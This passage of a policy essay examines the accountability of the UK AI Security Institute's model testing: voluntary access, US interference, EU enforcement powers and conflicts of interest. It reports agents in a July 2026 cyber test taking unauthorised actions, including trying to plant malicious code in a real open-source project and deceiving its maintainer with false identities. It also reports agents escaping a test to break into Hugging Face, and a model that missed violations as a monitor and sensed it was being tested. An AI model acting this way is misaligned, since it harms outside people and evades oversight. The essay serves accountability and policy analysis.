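In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government attributed the Network's new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, but did not explain why the word "safety" was removed. Members may have been retreating from the subject. AISI and CAISI had both dropped the word earlier in 2025, and the Network now presents outside testing as a way to support "trusted adoption" of AI. Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after the one on agents. However, the first exercise, held before the name change, had already put methods ahead of safety findings, and Singapore and South Korea continued to test for data leaks after the change.

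The change could also be boundary work. Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is, or whether to regulate it, can still agree on how to divide up test questions. Calling their shared work "measurement" leaves each government free to decide what to do about the results.

American participation partly supports this reading. The United States played only a small part in the second exercise and none in the third, although Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists it among the attendees of the Network's July 2025 meeting. CAISI then hosted the San Diego meeting, and the July 2026 document draws heavily on draft guidance from CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

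CAISI's official task is to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part in the Network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A body with those aims may find it easier to join a network for measurement than one for safety.

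No member has published its reasons, so this is an inference from timing. Boundary work still seems the better explanation, because it accounts for both the name and the closer American involvement. But both explanations could be true, since members may have kept the United States involved partly by leaving questions about harm to each government.

### The private American framework

The United States cooperates on measurement but has not shared its own rules for testing. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine advanced models up to 30 days before release. On 4 August, officials discussed the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. The White House planned to give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The order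 also classified the process for measuring models' cyber abilities. It was unclear whether any foreign government would be among the "trusted partners" with early access to models.

Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected that the rules were both secret and voluntary.

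In one respect the framework is closer to an approved protocol than anything the Network has produced, because it is meant to settle in advance which models the government will examine and on what terms. The government has also shown that it will act against a model. Forlini reports that in June it used export controls to effectively take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, and worked with the company on their security before they returned. But other members have not seen the framework's rules, so they cannot adopt or criticise them. The secrecy is also hard to reconcile with the February consensus that evaluators should explain their methods.

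Some secrecy would be compatible with that consensus. In a paper that AISI summarises, the Canadian institute recommends being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding sensitive material, such as cyber test questions and ways to break a model's safeguards. Under that approach, the United States could keep its cyber tasks classified and still publish the rules for deciding which models to test and how.

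## No right of access and no regulator: the case against the resemblance

The Network cannot penalise testers who ignore its guidance, and AISI cannot penalise companies that refuse a test. Uniroyal ran new animal studies on Alar because the EPA had the power to take the product off the market. Nobody in Britain has that power over a frontier model. A critic can therefore accept that AISI's tests look like a regulator's but still object that they lack two things in Jasanoff's table: a legal requirement to do the work, and courts, auditors and legislators who check it.

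### Access by agreement

AISI gets unreleased models through voluntary arrangements with developers. The earliest dates from the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where leading AI companies agreed that governments should take part in testing models before release. But according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the House of Commons science committee found in 2024 that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models, and wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused.

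Access later improved. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that AISI was getting recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The government signed memoranda of understanding with all three companies in 2025, but these are not legally binding. They describe cooperation in broad terms and do not fix how long AISI gets with a model or whether the company can ask for changes to its findings.

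Independent testers have asked for more openness than AISI provides. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, asks outside testers who work inside AI companies to publish their methods, their findings, the access they had and the terms they worked under. AISI discloses many of its findings but much less about the terms it works under.

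Developers have reasons to cooperate with AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that its pre-deployment tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, and a company would rather learn of these before its customers do. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri also point out that AISI depends on the companies' goodwill, and that only legislation could change this.

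### The White House request

In September 2026 Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos 5.1 but did not give it to AISI. The company said that only a set of American organisations could use it and that it was working with the US government to widen access. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked about the decision in the Commons (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

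On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described this as AISI's second blow that month. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. The official said this policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report the day after it appeared. Anthropic appeared to have complied, though neither company would comment.

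On 11 October, less than three weeks after the request became public, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed it, as carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the British government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

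Seventeen days would hardly matter in a pesticide review, but AISI published its first Mythos results in less time than that. AISI could presumably have tested the publicly released models as an ordinary customer, but some of its tests require the developer's safeguards to be off, which an ordinary customer cannot arrange.

A manufacturer that withheld a required safety study from the EPA would risk its product's registration, whereas Anthropic risked no penalty under British law. It had good reason to listen to the White House, which had used export controls against its models in June. Official pressure affects what AI companies do, but in this case it came from the US government and worked against AISI.

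### Findings without a regulator

Even with full access, AISI can only report what it finds. *Guardrails for growth*, a report that MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026, praises the institute's work but states that "AISI is not a regulator". The committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and the company disagree about a model's safety.

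The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, two of which directly affect how test results are used. Britain has no official definition of acceptable risk, so Mythos Preview's score on expert cyber tasks was neither a pass nor a fail. It also has no power to restrict or halt a release, so even if a model clearly failed, the company would decide what to do. The FDA weighed the studies of bisphenol A to decide whether to keep permitting the chemical, whereas AISI's results mostly inform a company's decision about its own product.

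Asked in July 2025 about statutory powers for AISI, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should control most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That makes sense for software that reads X-rays, since a medical regulator can examine it where doctors use it. It works badly for a model that helps criminals break into computers, because no industry regulator oversees how criminals use it.

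### The letter to the Prime Minister

Officials other than regulators can use scientific advice. Jasanoff's definition refers to official decisions, which a prime minister also makes. On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors warned the prime minister that AI companies were using AI to build their next models (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee and control them.

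*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports some of the test results used to support the warning. AISI had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra review transcripts that contained known safety violations. The model missed violations in 19% of the transcripts, and in 51% when it also saw the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces as it works. In 85% of runs it suspected that it was being tested. These error rates matter to the argument because, if developers hand more of their research to AI, they will probably need AI to check it too.

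The next day Burnham read two passages of the letter aloud to the Liaison Committee, the MPs who chair other Commons committees. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes the transcript. Burnham told the MPs that humans must remain in control of AI, and proposed four principles for an international agreement: control at every level, transparency about risks, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) adds that Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and commits AISI to publishing details of new international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in December.

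It is hard to tell how much of this came from the letter. Burnham credited AISI as well as conversations with AI companies and other leaders, and had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. The letter arrived one day before a statement on which Burnham had already taken "considerable advice", so it probably supported a decision that was mostly made. It could still count as regulatory science, since the EPA also used its cancer principles to justify decisions it wanted to take, and Jasanoff regards advisers as taking part in policy whether or not they admit it.

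The letter is good evidence that AISI's work reaches decision-makers, but none of the decisions required a company to do anything. Burnham asked developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

### The European Union's AI Office

The European Union belongs to the same Network and has given its testers much stronger powers. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. Under the Act as passed in 2024, developers' duties began on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

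The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. If a developer's documents are insufficient, the AI Office can run its own evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

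The EU AI Act does not make developers wait for approval before they release a model, so European officials may also see one late, but they can penalise developers that refuse access. They could now use a bad result in a hacking test, like those AISI and the AI Office ran for the Network, to help justify an order, while British officials could use it only to support a recommendation. The Network's members therefore differ too much for a single conclusion about incentives.

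### Dependence on the companies

A tester that relies on companies' goodwill may hesitate to embarrass them. AISI has been close to the AI companies from the start. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, explains that evaluators who hope for a job at a company, or for access to its next model, have a reason to go easy on the current one. The AI Evaluator Forum's independence checklist covers only whether staff work for the company during the evaluation, so it would miss a pending job offer or a job that ended the month before. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

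Bak-Coleman writes about private evaluators, but AISI has similar problems. It pays less than the private sector, so its staff have a reason to move to the companies they test, and it needs access to those companies' next models.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, has objected to a related case. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to go on chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to Narayan, Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". ARIA is separate from AISI, so the case is evidence of how close British AI policy is to the industry, but it does not show bias in AISI's tests.

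There is also evidence of independence. Taxpayers fund AISI and no AI company owns it, which meets one of the AI Evaluator Forum's basic conditions. It has also published alarming results, such as those Computing reported in *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, but these are weaker evidence because a report that a model is unusually capable can help to sell it. AISI's findings on cheating are more persuasive, as is the directors' statement to Burnham that nobody knows how to make a model consistently act as its developers intend, because neither does much to help sell a model.

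The reports attribute the September episode to the White House, not to a company punishing AISI for a bad result, so it does not support the charge of industry influence. But outsiders cannot tell whether AISI has softened or shelved a finding to protect its access. Publishing the terms on which companies may comment on its drafts would help settle this.

### The July 2026 incident

AISI's own conduct came into question in the summer of 2026. Between 25 and 28 July it ran 122 cyber tests on agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In ten runs the agents took 19 actions that AISI had not authorised, some of which involved real people and systems outside the test. Agents built on Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to win over a maintainer. The attempt failed,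 and AISI found no resulting harm.

eWeek notes that AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, to measure the most the models could do. Ordinary customers do not get that combination, so the results say little about everyday use. But AISI had chosen those conditions, and the maintainer had not agreed to take part.

AISI disclosed the number of runs, the models involved and the test conditions. In October it published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, for which it replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, although newer Claude models attacked less often. This is useful research on the models, but a review of AISI itself would have to establish who approved the internet connection and what could have stopped a run sooner.

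Few outsiders are in a position to carry out such a review. Anthropic published an assessment that called the model's behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", but it is hardly a neutral judge of a test of its own product. Britain has no legislation on frontier AI safety, so no inspector has a statutory duty to examine tests of this kind. The government has asked AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre to work out how to respond to incidents involving agents, so AISI will help design the response to the kind of incident it had just had.

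That leaves Parliament and the press to hold AISI to account. In 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, placed a letter in the libraries of both Houses promising to keep them informed of AISI's work. On 13 October 2026 AISI appeared before MPs alongside senior officials, after former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and representatives of four AI companies had given evidence (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). This counts as legislative oversight, one of the items in Jasanoff's accountability entry. But AISI says the sensitivity of its work prevents it from publishing the full scope of its methods and research objectives, so MPs may not know what to ask.

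Courts play little part in AISI's work, and this may be the most important difference from the EPA. The conflict that made regulatory science distinctive in Jasanoff's cases mostly came from parties with something to lose. Velsicol, for example, attacked the EPA's cancer principles because its pesticides were at stake. AISI makes no binding decisions about models, so companies have little to challenge, and their lawyers have no reason to contest details such as its choice of token limit.

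### Should testing be compulsory?

Ministers have defended voluntary testing mainly by pointing to its results. In a December 2025 government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan argued that working directly with developers allows AISI to find and fix vulnerabilities before a system comes into wide use. In July 2026 Narayan told MPs that legislation might eventually have a place, but that AISI already had access to the leading companies' models.

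That second argument became much weaker in September. On 4 September, Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient, after OpenAI's agents had escaped the limits of a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. On 23 September, the day before Politico's story, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The measures announced that day covered cyber defence and incident reporting but included no duty to submit models.

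The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, has criticised the government's whole approach to AI. In a debate on 4 June, a peer cited its view that the approach was chronically insufficient and "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The criticism matters for the moral half of serviceable truth, because private arrangements between officials and companies do little to reassure the people exposed to a risk.

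A legal duty would also have problems. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, which the business committee describes as beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could apply the duty to any company selling a model in Britain, much as the EU does in its own market. But in September such a law would have made Anthropic choose between Britain's rules and the White House's request, and the company might have delayed its British launch. The law would also have to define what companies must submit, because a model on its own behaves differently from an agent with tools, passwords and internet access. A company that did only what the law required might submit a model with its safeguards still on.

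These are reasons to draft a duty carefully, but they do not show that goodwill is enough. A statute would at least still bind a company that changed its mind about cooperating. It would do less against pressure from Washington, which is what caused the trouble in September.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should depend less on early access and help build a private testing industry. AISI would develop Inspect into a standard tool for the industry and help set requirements for firms that test AI for the government, especially in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which checks the competence of laboratories and certifiers, could then certify the firms that met those requirements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concede that this goes beyond AISI's present remit and would need a political decision.

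The plan would make AISI more like the FDA, whose preferred laboratories follow a set code. Firms would adopt AISI's methods to win government contracts, so public spending would provide some of the incentive that the law does not. But private testers would have the conflicts of interest that Bak-Coleman describes, and certification would not give them the right to see unreleased models.
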